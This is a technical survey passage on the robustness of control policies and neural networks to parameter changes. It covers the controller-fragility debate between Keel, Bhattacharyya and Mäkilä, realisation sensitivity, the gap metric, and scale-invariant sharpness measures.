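Lippi points out that many parameter errors have no first-order effect on the action in a given state, because Λ has at most as many independent rows as the plant has actions. With one action and 253 weights, at least 252 independent directions of change have no such effect. These directions differ between states, so fewer of them are harmless over a whole run. His proof that the trajectory shift stays bounded assumes that a separate controller keeps the loop stable whatever the network's parameters are. It therefore doesn't show how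 large a change would destabilise a loop without such a controller.

The direction of a weight change can matter more than its size. Oksanen moved a network trained for a tractor with fast steering to a simulated tractor with slower steering, where it failed on 352 of 512 test paths. Multiplying all the feedback gains by a common factor gave a stable loop only for factors between about 1.1 and 2.5, so the original gains were just outside the stable range. With the best common factor found in a search, the network still failed on 170 paths. Two large language models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, then edited the weights, with up to 25 simulated trials each. Both weakened the network's response to sideways error and strengthened its response to the commanded wheel angle. One of the final networks failed on none of the 512 paths, and the other failed on one.

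### From shifted actions to lost return

A shifted action affects the return through its immediate reward and through the states that follow. Let G(θ) be the return with parameters θ. The *advantage* Adv(s, a) is the gain or loss in return from taking action a once in state s and then going back to the old policy. The *performance difference lemma*, which Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002, gives the exact effect of a parameter change:

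G(θ + e) − G(θ) = 1/(1 − γ) × the average of Adv(s, π(s; θ + e)).

The average is over the states that the *changed* policy visits, with less weight on later ones. This is why the linear cost formula contains the states under the new gain. A change can look harmless in every state that the old policy visits and still hurt performance by leading the plant to other states.

For small changes, the states visited by the old policy are a good enough substitute. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Action Shaping*, prove this for any small shift h(s) added to the actions. They study an extra output layer that helps during training and that engineers remove before deployment, but the result also applies to h(s) = J(s)e:

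G(θ + e) − G(θ) ≈ 1/(1 − γ) × the average of ∇Q(s) · J(s)e.

Here ∇Q(s) is the slope of the expected return with respect to the action in state s. The remaining error is proportional to the square of the change.

Chen and colleagues also show that the first-order term vanishes when the policy is optimal, which matches the 2% and 31% in the running example. Very small parameter changes therefore barely affect the return of any optimal policy, so a test that uses only such changes cannot separate a robust optimum from a fragile one. The two differ in how quickly the return falls as the changes grow.

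The approximation requires that rewards and action shifts be bounded, and that the expected return and the next-state probabilities vary smoothly with the action. The running example violates the boundedness condition because its cost and action shift both grow with the state. The error bound also contains a term with 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when γ = 0.99, so the proof guarantees accuracy only for very small shifts.

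Some analyses use a simpler bound. *Collaborative Yet Personalized Policy Training* (2026) relies on a lemma that the return changes by at most a constant L times the length of the parameter change. L grows with the largest reward, the number of available actions, the sensitivity of the action probabilities to the parameters, and how long the starting state keeps affecting the plant.

The constant L may not exist if the closed loop is chaotic, meaning that nearby trajectories separate exponentially while staying within a bounded region. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023) shows that the return can then be a fractal function of the parameters, with no usable slope, even if nothing in the plant is random. According to *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the return of a smooth system is Lipschitz continuous, so L exists, if the exponential rate of separation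 λ is below −ln γ, which is about 1% a step for γ = 0.99. Above that threshold, the bound on the change in return scales with the parameter change raised to the power −ln γ/λ. If trajectories separate by 5% a step, the power is about 0.21, so making the parameter change 1,000 times smaller reduces the bound on the lost return only about fourfold.

### What an adversary on the actions can imitate

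Suppose the state stays within a bounded region, and a parameter change moves no action in that region by more than c. An adversary who sees the state and can add an error of up to c to each action can reproduce the change exactly, by adding

π(s; θ + e) − π(s; θ)

in every state. The adversary's worst attack is at least as harmful as the worst such parameter change. A guarantee against action errors of size c therefore also covers these parameter changes.

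The reverse does not hold. In the running example, if the state stays within 10 of zero, a gain error of 0.1 changes the action by at most 1. If the state starts at zero, no gain error moves it, but an adversary who can add 1 to each action drives it towards 3.33. If the state starts at 10, lowering the gain by 0.1 only slows its return to zero, so that it shrinks by 20% a step instead of 30%. The adversary can keep the state from falling below 3.33.

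The adversary's freedom to choose a new error at each step contributes less to this gap than one might expect, because in a Markov decision process with discounted rewards, a worst-case adversary can use a fixed rule that assigns one error to each state. In the running example, the rule is to push away from zero with full force, so the error jumps from −1 to +1 as the state crosses zero. A policy with a single gain cannot produce that jump. A large network could come close, but it might need a large weight change. Lee and Yoon's proposition infers robustness to action errors from robustness to parameter changes, which is the harder direction.

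The restriction to a bounded region is essential. If k falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the running example becomes x(t+1) = 1.1 x(t). Starting from 1, the state passes 10 after 25 steps. The error in the action is then more than 4, and it keeps growing with the state. An adversary limited to a fixed c can't reproduce this growing error. Under the original gain, it can never hold the state further from zero than c/0.3, however large c is. A policy can therefore be stable under every bounded push and still become unstable when its gain is wrong.

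Letting the adversary's limit grow with the state closes this gap. If the action error can be as large as c|x|, each step multiplies the state's size by at most 0.7 + c, so the loop is stable for any c below 0.3. This is the small-gain theorem again, with the gain error as the error inside the loop. Hu and colleagues note that such guarantees also cover errors that vary over time or depend nonlinearly on the state. Because the test covers all these errors, it allows only gain changes smaller than 0.3 in either direction, although the loop stays stable under a fixed increase in k of up to 1.7.

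A motor's limited force also bounds the action error in every state. But the bound c may then have to equal the motor's entire range, so a guarantee for all errors up to c would have to hold even against an adversary with complete control of the motor.

### Bounds for networks with altered weights

To apply this to a neural network, an engineer needs to know how much a change in the weights can change the actions. Cao and Furieri (2025), in *Distributed Control of Network Systems*, prove a bound for graph neural networks, which pass messages between neighbouring machines. Each layer adds to the bound its change multiplied by the sizes of the other layers, and the total is proportional to the size of the input. If the input is the state, the bound grows with the state, as the error does in the running example.

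*Firing Rate Neural Network Implementations of Model Predictive Control* (2026) bounds the difference between the actions of an original and an altered network when both networks' internal activity settles much faster than the plant moves. The bound requires the altered network to be contractive, meaning that its activity converges to the same values from any starting point. It applies to actions at a given plant state and does not cover how the plant's state then evolves.

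Cao and Furieri bound the difference between trajectories by keeping the learned weights from destabilising the loop. They assume that the plant is already stable or has been stabilised by simple fixed controllers. The learned part of the policy estimates recent disturbances by comparing the state with a model's prediction, and these estimates limit how strongly the learned part can act. In their simulations with 1 to 10 moving agents, even untrained policies of this kind brought the system to rest, while a graph network without the stabilising design did not.

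A similar policy for the running example would keep the gain at 0.5 and add m times the last push:

x(t+1) = 0.7 x(t) + w(t) + m w(t−1).

No value of m makes this loop unstable if the policy calculates the last push correctly. But the policy has to calculate it from its model of the plant. If the true coefficient is 1.3 instead of the model's 1.2, the estimate contains an extra 0.1 x(t−1). The loop's stability then depends on m, and any m above 2 makes it unstable. The fixed gain of 0.5 is also a stored number, and changing it can still make the loop unstable.

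The bound is loose. Cao and Furieri acknowledge that it is above zero even when the weights are identical, because the policy chooses part of its action at random. Their proof also assumes that similar actions lead to similar trajectories. For a nonlinear plant, this requires a stronger condition than the finite amplification stated in the theorem. The separate result that the loop remains stable does not depend on this assumption.

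### What fixed parameter changes leave out

A fixed parameter change can't reproduce independent shocks, because a gain error leaves a state of zero at zero. It also can't reproduce a delay, because a delay makes the action depend on an earlier state, while u = −kx depends only on the current state, whatever the value of k. Oksanen's repaired networks had to compensate for a delay of 0.45 seconds instead of 0.2, but that doesn't show that a parameter change can reproduce a delay.

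A gain error can reproduce the effect of an unmatched plant error on stability, but not on the plant's motion. Suppose the cart's wheels are 20% larger than assumed, so that its position changes by 0.12v a step instead of 0.1v. A 20% increase in the gain on position gives the closed loop the same eigenvalues as the larger wheels do. It can also give the same wheel speeds, but the positions differ by 20%. A gain error with the same effect on stability exists whenever the actions can steer a linear plant to any state, because, as Gravell and colleagues recall, a suitable choice of gains can then place the eigenvalues of the closed loop anywhere. But to find that gain error, an engineer has to know the plant error already, and could instead change the wheels in the simulator.

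## The dispute over fragile controllers

A controller designed to withstand errors in the plant may not withstand errors in its own coefficients, even though a gain error acts on the loop like a plant error. In *Robust, fragile, or optimal?*, Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997) gave examples of controllers, designed by standard optimal and robust methods including H-infinity, for which vanishingly small changes to the coefficients could make the closed loop unstable. They called such controllers *fragile*.

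The control theorist P. M. Mäkilä objected a year later, in *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (Mäkilä, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998). He argued that the problem was already well known, that the examples were poorly chosen, and that either a different optimisation criterion or a different implementation would fix the problem. Keel and Bhattacharyya disagreed on all counts in their reply. Later calculations support much of Mäkilä's case, though at least one of the controllers was fragile.

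### A controller with three coefficients

The disputed controllers have memory, and engineers write them as *transfer functions*. These are ratios of two polynomials in s, where s stands for taking the rate of change. The controller

K(s) = (12s + 12)/(s − 7)

produces its action u from the control error e (the target minus the measurement) by the rule du/dt − 7u = 12 de/dt + 12e. Its policy parameters are 12, 12 and −7. Moreira and Basilio (2007), in *Fragility problem revisited*, apply it to a plant from the 1997 paper:

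G(s) = (s − 1)/((s − 2)(s + 1)).

The factor s − 2 makes the plant unstable, and the s − 1 in the numerator makes it hard to stabilise.

The closed loop is stable if every root of its *characteristic polynomial* has a negative real part. This polynomial is the product of the two denominators plus the product of the two numerators. If the loop's gain is κ times its design value, the polynomial is

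(s − 2)(s + 1)(s − 7) + 12κ(s − 1)(s + 1) = (s + 1)[s² + (12κ − 9)s + (14 − 12κ)].

The roots of the quadratic have negative real parts exactly when 12κ − 9 and 14 − 12κ are both positive. The loop is therefore stable for gains between 0.75 and 1.167 times the design value.

Now suppose each coefficient can be wrong by a fraction r, independently of the others. The constant term of the characteristic polynomial is 2 × 7 − 12, where the 12 is the second of the two. The worst case lowers the 7 and raises the 12, and the loop loses stability when

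14(1 − r) = 12(1 + r),

which gives r = 1/13, or 7.69%. The other conditions for stability still hold at that point.

A loop with a narrow gain margin always has a low tolerance for coefficient errors, because such errors can change the controller's gain. Multiplying every numerator coefficient by 1 + r and every denominator coefficient by 1 − r multiplies the gain by (1 + r)/(1 − r). With r = 1/13, this factor is 1.167, the upper gain limit.

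### How the 1997 measure exaggerated

Keel and Bhattacharyya used a different measure, the *relative parametric stability margin*. It treats the coefficients as a vector p, finds the length ρ of the shortest change that makes the loop unstable, and divides it by the length of p:

relative margin = ρ / ‖p‖.

For the controller above, the shortest such change turns the second 12 into 12.4 and the 7 into 6.2, because 2 × 6.2 = 12.4. The change has length 0.89 and the coefficient vector has length 18.4, so the relative margin is 4.9%. This is lower than 7.69% because only the change's total length counts, so most of it can fall on the 7, which moves by 11%.

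The measure also depends on the unit of time. If the engineer measures time in milliseconds instead of seconds, the same controller becomes (12s + 0.012)/(s − 0.007), and its relative margin falls from 4.9% to about 0.007%. The machine has not changed and still tolerates independent errors of 7.69% in each coefficient. Neural networks have a similar problem, since rescaling can change the size of their weights without changing the actions they output.

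The most extreme figure in the 1997 paper comes from a controller for an electromagnetic suspension. Its 14 coefficients range in size from about 1,500 to 8 × 10¹⁷, and its relative margin is 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ percent. Keel and Bhattacharyya took this as the percentage by which all the coefficients could vary. But Moreira and Basilio found that the change that produced the figure lowers the smallest coefficient by 80% and alters no other by more than 0.0001%. The change looks tiny only because the measure divides it by the length of a vector containing a number near 10¹⁸.

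Moreira and Basilio then calculated the percentage that the 1997 paper had claimed to report. For each frequency, they found the smallest proportional error in the coefficients that would let the loop sustain an oscillation at that frequency. The smallest of these errors over all frequencies is the tolerance.

| Controller | Relative margin | Tolerance for independent proportional errors | Gain limit that binds first |
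|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ % | 6.58% | not reported |
| Designed for a high upper gain limit | 0.000021% | 0.0377% | 0.9992 |
| The same, with corrected coefficients | 0.000086% | 0.14% | 0.9965 |
| H-infinity design with a weighting function | 1.16% | 4.34% | 0.917 |
| First-order controller with arbitrary settings | 7.21% | 11.17% | 1.252 |

The correction removes the suspension controller's fragility. It raises the figure in the second row about 1,800-fold, but an error of 0.04% is still enough to destabilize that loop.

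### The controller that was fragile

The controller in the second row is for the plant G(s) from the worked example. Its designers wanted the loop to stay stable if the gain rose. The loop stays stable up to 3.5 times the design gain, but it becomes unstable if the gain falls by 0.08%.

Mäkilä criticised the 1997 paper again in *Fragility and robustness puzzles* (1999). According to Moreira and Basilio, he found that an inaccurate intermediate result had made this controller's coefficients wrong. With the correct coefficients, the loop still becomes unstable if the gain falls by 0.35%, so the mistake made the fragility worse but did not cause it.

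A motor that delivers 99.9% of the commanded force also destabilises the 1997 version. The controller was designed to tolerate increases in gain and had almost no protection against decreases, whether in the plant or in the controller itself. The example therefore doesn't show a controller that is robust to changes in the plant and fragile only to changes in its own parameters.

A routine calculation of gain and phase margins would have revealed this, since the phase margin here is 0.17°. Another standard measure is the *maximum sensitivity*, the largest factor by which feedback amplifies a disturbance to the plant's output at any frequency. Alfaro and Vilanova (2012), in *Fragility-Rings*, treat a value of about 2 as minimally acceptable. A lower gain limit of 0.9992 implies a value above 1,000. Keel and Bhattacharyya noted in 1997 that fragility usually appears as extremely poor gain and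 phase margins, so the two sides disagreed less on this point than their exchange suggests.

On 32-bit hardware, rounding the controller's coefficients would have been a smaller danger than uncertainty in the plant's gain. Whidborne and Gu (2002), in *Optimal Finite-Precision Controller and Filter Implementations Using Floating-Point Arithmetic*, show that floating-point storage changes a number by at most a fraction 2^−(m+1) of its value, where m is the number of bits for its digits. The common 32-bit format has 23 such bits, so the error is at most 0.000006%, about 6,000 times smaller than this controller's tolerance. A 16-bit format with 10 such bits allows an error of up to 0.049%, which exceeds the tolerance. Few engineers know a real plant's gain to within 0.08%.

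### Changing the criterion

Moreira and Basilio blame the design goal for the narrow margin. When they minimised the maximum sensitivity instead, they got the first-order controller

K(s) = (4027s + 4037.5)/(s − 3023),

which tolerates gains from 0.75 to 1.50 times the design value and errors of 14.2% in each coefficient. In the fourth row of the table, they traced the low gain margin to the *weighting function*, which sets how much each frequency counts in the design. Changing one number in it from 0.1 to 0.2 raised the tolerance from 4.34% to 7.69%.

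These results support Mäkilä's claim that a better criterion removes fragility, but the new first-order controller is highly sensitive to rapid sensor errors and delay. It amplifies rapid sensor errors about 4,027 times, compared with 12 times for the controller (12s + 12)/(s − 7). With time in seconds, an added delay of about 0.3 milliseconds makes its loop unstable, while the other loop remains stable up to about 90 milliseconds. An engineer who compared only coefficient tolerances would choose the new controller, with 14.2% against 7.69%, even though it would fail with almost any real sensor or computer.

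Moreira and Basilio acknowledge that a practical design must also consider noise, limits on the action and errors in the plant model. Mäkilä (2001) makes a related point in *On stability, robustness and fragility*, with examples in which specifications on the sensitivity and complementary sensitivity functions are not enough to protect against errors in the plant and controller. Both functions depend only on the product of plant and controller, so they can look good even when the controller's own gain is very large.

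Keel and Bhattacharyya also compared the fragile optimum with the arbitrary first-order controller in the last row of the table, which tolerates far larger errors. Moreira and Basilio reply that this controller is close to optimal for a different goal, tolerance of an error added to the plant's transfer function. The exact optimum for that goal is (12s + 12)/(s − 7), which they call non-fragile. Its tolerance of 7.69% makes that label reasonable, but it is lower than the arbitrary controller's 11.17%.

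### The same controller in different numbers

Mäkilä's claim about implementation concerns the *realisation*, the set of numbers a computer stores to run a controller. Many realisations can produce identical actions but differ greatly in their sensitivity to rounding.

Suppose a controller smooths its measurements with four identical stages in a row. Each stage adds its input to 0.9 times its own previous output, and it becomes unstable only if the 0.9 rises by 11%, to 1. An engineer could also multiply the stages out and calculate the final output y directly from its last four values:

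y(t) = 3.6 y(t−1) − 4.86 y(t−2) + 2.916 y(t−3) − 0.6561 y(t−4) + input.

With exact arithmetic, the two versions are the same filter. Rounding every coefficient to three decimal places changes only the last one, from 0.6561 to 0.656, an error of 0.015%. But 3.6 − 4.86 + 2.916 − 0.656 is exactly 1, so a constant output then sustains itself forever without any input.

Storing the coefficients of the multiplied-out polynomial in this way is called the *companion form*. In a closed loop, feedback also affects whether such an error grows, so the engineer has to analyse the controller and plant together. Whidborne and Gu do this for a controller with four internal variables. In matrix form, the controller updates its internal state z from the measurement y and then calculates the action:

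z(t+1) = A z(t) + B y(t), u(t) = C z(t) + D y(t).

Replacing the controller's matrices A, B and C with T⁻¹AT, T⁻¹B and CT leaves its actions unchanged for any invertible matrix T. Whidborne and Gu choose T to minimise an index of how far rounding can move the roots of the loop's characteristic polynomial.

| Realisation | Sensitivity index |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| Best for the controller on its own | 2.2 × 10⁹ |
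| Balanced, a standard choice | 1.4 × 10⁶ |
| Best found for the closed loop | 5.3 × 10³ |

The index is based on squared sensitivities, so the last realisation reduces the estimated movement of the roots by a factor of about 2,000. The realisation that was best for the controller alone was a poor choice for the loop.

Rounding errors also depend on the type of arithmetic. *Fixed-point* storage, which keeps a set number of decimal or binary places, produces errors of the same absolute size in every coefficient, while floating-point errors are proportional to the coefficient. Higher precision doesn't always solve the problem, because controllers that sample faster can need more of it. Keel and Bhattacharyya (1998), in *Stability margins and digital implementation of controllers*, found in a set of examples that a digital controller's coefficient margin often shrinks as it samples faster. The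 four-stage filter shows a likely reason. At ten times the sampling rate, each stage has to keep about 99% of its value per step to smooth over the same period. In companion form, an error of about 0.00000001 in the last coefficient is then enough to cause instability, and 32-bit rounding can produce a larger error.

The number of coefficients may also matter. *On the Fragility of High-Dimensional Controllers* (Abdallah and Perez-Gonzalez, 2012), submitted to a 1998 conference, models the acceptable controllers as a ball and the numbers that a computer can store as a grid. If the ball's radius stays fixed while the number of coefficients grows, the chance that the ball contains any grid point falls to zero. The geometry is correct, but the paper gives no evidence that the radius stays fixed for real controllers. Still, rounding n coefficients by up to h each can move the coefficient vector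 a distance of h√n, so a fixed limit on that distance becomes harder to meet as n grows.

All realisations of the controller with the 0.9992 gain limit produce the same actions, so choosing a different one could not have improved its gain margin.

### One distance for plants and controllers

Engineers can avoid dependence on a controller's realisation by measuring changes in its behaviour rather than in its coefficients. The *gap metric* does this by measuring the distance between the *graphs* of two systems. *Networked Robust Stabilization* (Gu and Qiu, 2014) defines a system's graph as the set of all its finite-energy input-output pairs. For a constant gain, the graph amounts to a straight line through the origin, and the gap between two gains is the sine of the angle between their lines.

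The gap between two systems ranges from 0, when they are identical, to 1. It is small when feedback affects both systems in nearly the same way. The documentation for MathWorks' *gapmetric* function, which calculates the gap, gives the example of the plants 1/(s − 0.001), which is unstable, and 1/(s + 0.001), which is stable. The gap between them is only 0.002, and the same simple controller gives nearly identical closed loops with both.

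This distance treats plant and controller symmetrically. Georgiou and Smith (1990), in *Robust Control of Feedback Systems with Combined Plant and Controller Uncertainty*, proved that if a controller stabilises every plant within a certain gap of the design plant, then the design plant is stable with every controller within the same gap of the design controller. The MathWorks documentation gives an inequality for changes to both at once:

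arcsin b(P₂, C₂) ≥ arcsin b(P₁, C₁) − arcsin δ(P₁, P₂) − arcsin δ(C₁, C₂).

Here δ is the gap and b is the loop's stability margin. The margin is 1 divided by the largest amplification from disturbances at the plant's input and output to the controller's input and output. Changes to the plant and controller therefore share one allowance. In the documentation's example, b is 0.196 and the plant changes by 0.139, which leaves at least 0.058 for the controller.

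The one-number plant from earlier sections, with coefficient 1.2 and gain 0.5, has b = 0.263. Lowering the gain to 0.2, the limit of stability, moves the controller by exactly 0.263. The equivalent plant error, which raises the coefficient to 1.5, also moves the plant by 0.263 in the Vinnicombe version of the gap. This version compares systems frequency by frequency, and the same software calculates it.

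Georgiou and Smith's result therefore gives some support to Mäkilä's claim that the problem was already known. It also shows that a controller with a large b cannot be robust to changes in the plant but fragile to changes of the same size in its own behaviour. Multiplying a controller's gain by κ changes the controller by a gap of at most |1 − κ|/(1 + κ), so the controller with the 0.9992 limit has b no higher than 0.0004. The first-order redesign that amplifies sensor errors 4,027 times has b no higher than 1/4,027, so calculating b would reveal the weakness of both designs. However, b depends on the units of the signals, and engineers have to choose weighting functions before they can use it in a design.

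A robustness margin in the gap metric covers changes in a controller's behaviour, but it doesn't show how much an error in a stored coefficient would change that behaviour. Perturbing the coefficients tests this. A rounding error of 0.0001 can change the four-stage filter's behaviour drastically in one realisation and hardly at all in another. Paattilammi and Mäkilä (1999), in *Fragility and robustness*, met this problem in controlling a paper machine's headbox, the part that spreads the pulp. They used McFarlane–Glover loop shaping, which maximises robustness to errors in a particular factorisation of the plant. Georgiou and Smith (1990), in *Optimal robustness in the gap metric*, had shown that this is equivalent to maximising robustness in the gap. Paattilammi and Mäkilä nevertheless advise against the companion form, and warn that several standard rules of thumb can fail to reveal fragility.

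### Designing for errors in the gains

Keel and Bhattacharyya proposed two remedies, simpler controllers and design methods that allow for errors in the controller. In *Robust non-fragile LQ controllers*, Abdallah, Famularo and colleagues (1998) tried the second approach on a standard test problem, two masses joined by a spring of uncertain stiffness. A conventional robust design had a guaranteed cost of 1.54 if the gains were exact. When the guarantee also had to hold with all four gains drifting together by up to 10% in either direction, the best guaranteed cost rose to 1.7.

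The extra 10% in cost mainly adds a guarantee of performance, because the original design had already passed their stability test for drifts of up to 10%. They let all the gains drift by a common factor because independent errors in the gains made the problem much harder to solve. But a common factor on every gain has the same effect on the state as a motor that is too strong or too weak. This version of *non-fragile* design therefore also accounts for an uncertain motor, as does the random factor 1 + δ that Venkataraman and Seiler used in training.

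Engineers still pose the problem in this form. *Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters* (2026) considers a policy followed by a filter that alters unsafe actions. The engineer specifies a range of gains, then uses convex optimization to look for a policy that keeps the loop stable at every gain in that range.

Alfaro and Vilanova consider parameter changes of up to 20%, because engineers normally adjust a controller by hand when they put it into service, and changes of 10% to 20% are common. These are far larger than any rounding error. Alfaro and Vilanova call a controller fragile if such changes can raise its maximum sensitivity, the ordinary measure of robustness, by more than half. They tested the simple controllers that run most industrial processes. One tuning rule gave a maximum sensitivity of 1.59 both on a plant with a short delay and on one with a long delay. Changes of up to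 20% raised it by at most 17% on the first plant and 36% on the second. Neither controller is fragile by this definition, but the second is more affected by parameter changes, even though both had the same maximum sensitivity before the changes.

Li, Shakouri and Camlibel (2025), in *Fragility Analysis of Data-Driven Feedback Gains*, study gains calculated from recorded data without an exact plant model. They prove that any gain matrix that stabilises a known linear plant also tolerates some error. A gain calculated from data, however, has to stabilise every plant that could have produced the data. They call such a gain *extremely fragile* if an arbitrarily small change to it would destabilise at least one of those plants.

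The one-number plant shows how that can happen. Suppose an engineer does not know how strongly the action affects the state, and records the plant without disturbances while the policy u = −0.5x is running. The engineer can learn from the record only that the state shrinks by 30% a step. This is true of every plant x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) with a − 0.5b = 0.7, and the gain 0.5 stabilises all of them. If the gain changes to 0.5 + δ, the state is multiplied by 0.7 − δb at each step, so for any nonzero δ, some of these plants become unstable. On the real plant, where b is 1, the gain can fall by almost 0.3 before the loop becomes unstable. The engineer can't know this from the record, but could find out by varying the action independently of the state and recording the response.

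## When is a parameter change small?

Researchers usually measure a change to a neural network's weights by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared components. This measure depends on an arbitrary choice of scale, as do the coefficient margins of linear controllers. Two networks can produce exactly the same actions but respond very differently to weight changes of the same length.

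*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) shows that large changes to the weights of a network of *rectified linear units* (ReLUs) can leave its outputs unchanged. A ReLU keeps positive numbers as they are and turns negative numbers into zero, so multiplying its input by a positive number c multiplies its output by c. Multiplying one layer's weights by c and dividing the next layer's by c therefore doesn't change what the network computes.

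The smallest example has one unit and two weights:

f(s) = w₂ relu(w₁ s).

With weights (1, 1) or (10, 0.1), f(s) equals s for every positive s and zero otherwise. Adding 0.1 to w₂ raises the output by 10% with weights (1, 1) and doubles it with weights (10, 0.1).

The difference can decide whether a closed loop is stable. Suppose the policy u = −f(x) controls the scalar plant x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t), starting from a positive state. With weights (w₁, w₂) of either (1, 1) or (10, 0.1), the state shrinks by 80% a step. If we subtract 0.1 from w₂, the state still shrinks by 70% a step with weights (1, 1), but with weights (10, 0.1) the control becomes zero and the state grows by 20% a step.

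Dinh and colleagues studied *generalisation*, how well a network works on data not used in training. A common hypothesis was that networks generalise better when their training error, or *loss*, is flat, meaning that it barely rises when the weights change. The opposite of flatness, *sharpness*, can be measured by the loss's largest curvature in any direction. For the loss ½(f(1) − 1)², this curvature at a minimum is w₁² + w₂², which is 2 for weights (1, 1) and 100.01 for (10, 0.1). Increasing c raises the curvature without limit. Flatness can also be measured by the volume of the region around a minimum where the loss stays nearly constant. Dinh and colleagues prove that this volume is infinite for every non-trivial minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, so it can't be used to rank them.

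The proof shows that lopsided versions of a network exist, but not that training produces them. Rescaling also can't reduce the curvature below 2 here.

### What remains for tanh networks

Many control policies use tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. Some of the policies in *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* (Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues, 2017) have two hidden layers of 32 or 64 such units. Doubling the input to a tanh unit doesn't double its output, so the exact rescaling fails. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) notes that reordering the hidden units leaves the network's output unchanged for any type of unit. Reordering can't make a network sharper, but two policies that always give the same output can have very different weight vectors because of it.

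Rescaling the weights of a tanh network can still leave its output nearly unchanged, because tanh(z) is close to z when z is small. For example, the outputs of w₂ tanh(w₁ s) with weights (w₁, w₂) = (0.1, 10) and (0.01, 100) differ by at most about 0.3% for s between −1 and 1. But at s = 1, adding 0.1 to w₁ roughly doubles the output for (0.1, 10) and multiplies it by about 11 for (0.01, 100).

Changing the units of the observations and rescaling the weights to match leaves any network's actions exactly the same, but changes how sensitive they are to a given weight perturbation. If a sensor reports centimetres instead of metres, its readings are 100 times larger, and dividing the weights on that sensor by 100 restores every action. A change of fixed length in those weights then has 100 times the effect. Dinh and colleagues conclude that flatness has no meaning without a specified parameterisation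 and input form. This conclusion also holds for tanh networks, although their exact construction for ReLU networks does not.

### Scaling the change to each weight

One reply is to measure each change relative to the weight it alters. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, define *adaptive sharpness* as

the maximum of L(w + e) − L(w) over all changes e with ‖T⁻¹e‖ ≤ ρ,

where L is the loss and T is a diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values. If ‖·‖ is the largest component, every weight can change by up to a fraction ρ. With ρ = 0.1, the output of f can then rise by up to 21% with either pair of weights. Kwon and colleagues prove that rescaling never changes adaptive sharpness.

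Relative changes can also represent a sensor fault. Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, use the identity

W(h + ρAh) = (W + ρWA)h,

where h is the input to a layer with weights W, and A is a fixed matrix. In the first layer of a policy, h is the observation. A sensor that reads 5% high therefore has the same effect as a 5% increase in every weight on that sensor. An adaptive limit also allows those weights to change by different percentages, which a simple scale error in the sensor can't reproduce.

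Under the formula, a weight of zero cannot change. Kwon and colleagues add a small constant to the entries of T for stability, but this loses some of the adaptation to scale. They also point out that biases, the constants added inside a network, need a fixed scale instead of one based on their size.

A bigger drawback is that adaptive sharpness corrects only for rescaling. Many policies that choose between separate actions use a *softmax*, which turns a score for each action into probabilities that depend only on the differences between scores. Suppose the scores for two actions are 2s and s. Adding 99s to both makes them 101s and 100s but leaves the probabilities unchanged. If each weight can change by up to 1%, the difference at s = 1 stays between 0.97 and 1.03 with the original weights. With the new weights, it ranges from −1.01 to 3.01, so the policy can come to prefer the other action.

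*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) proves that this kind of shift can raise a related measure, an approximation to *relative flatness*, without limit while every prediction stays the same. Subtracting the average row from the last layer's weight matrix solves the problem and gives the lowest value among all the shifted versions. Transformers, the networks behind large language models, have further symmetries. Their attention layers use two matrices that affect the predictions only through their product, so inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between them changes no prediction. *Hide & Seek* (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) corrects for this by measuring changes along curved paths in weight space, which it has to approximate for real networks. Each correction removes only the symmetries its designers have identified, and a new architecture may have others.

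### Limiting the change in behaviour

A more general solution is to limit what the weight change does to the actions. Plappert and colleagues did this in 2017 for exploration, the part of training in which a policy tries unfamiliar actions. They added Gaussian noise to the weights at the start of each run and kept it fixed until the end. Because they found the size of weight noise hard to interpret, they set it by the root-mean-square change in the actions:

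d = √[ (1/N) Σᵢ E(πᵢ(s) − π̃ᵢ(s))² ],

where π and π̃ are the original and altered policies, N is the number of action components, and E averages over recorded states. Independent noise with standard deviation σ, added directly to the actions, gives d = σ. The method multiplies the size of the weight noise by 1.01 when d is below its target and divides by 1.01 when d is above it. *Hierarchical Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Autonomous Maze Navigation of Mobile Robots* (2025) uses a similar adjustment.

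For policies that choose among discrete actions, Plappert and colleagues measure a parameter change by the KL divergence between the original and perturbed policies' action probabilities. They set the target divergence to match a standard exploration method, which takes a random action with probability ε. For n actions, the target is −ln(1 − ε + ε/n), or 0.078 with four actions and ε = 0.1.

The KL divergence depends on how random the policy is. For Gaussian policies with a fixed standard deviation σ, shifting the average action by Δ gives a divergence of Δ²/(2σ²), so a shift of 0.1 gives 0.005 when σ is 1 and 0.5 when σ is 0.1. For a deterministic policy, any shift gives an infinite divergence. For small weight changes e, the average divergence is about ½ eᵀFe, where F is the *Fisher information matrix*. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026)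 discusses sharpness measures that are based on this matrix and do not change under reparameterisation. F has a row and a column for every weight, so it has to be approximated for large networks.

Both limits also depend on which states are averaged over, so a change within the limits can still make the loop unstable. In the running example with k = 0.5 and random pushes of standard deviation 1, the state has a standard deviation of 1.4. An average action change of 0.14 then corresponds to a gain error of 0.1, which is harmless. If engineers record the states in calmer conditions, with pushes a tenth as strong, the same action change corresponds to a gain error of 1, and lowering k by that much makes the loop unstable. A limit on the largest action change over a stated range of states avoids this problem but is harder to check for a neural network.

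A behavioural limit solves the rescaling problem, but it also removes much of the difference between a parameter perturbation and a control disturbance. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) restates the conversion from Lee and Yoon's argument from flat reward. A weight change of length r shifts the action by at most about ‖J‖r, where J contains the action's derivatives with respect to the weights. At s = 1, ‖J‖ is 1.4 for f with weights (1, 1) and 10 with weights (10, 0.1). Once the size of the action shift is fixed, the weights matter only because they restrict which shifts are possible. A large network can produce many different shifts, so this restriction may be weak.

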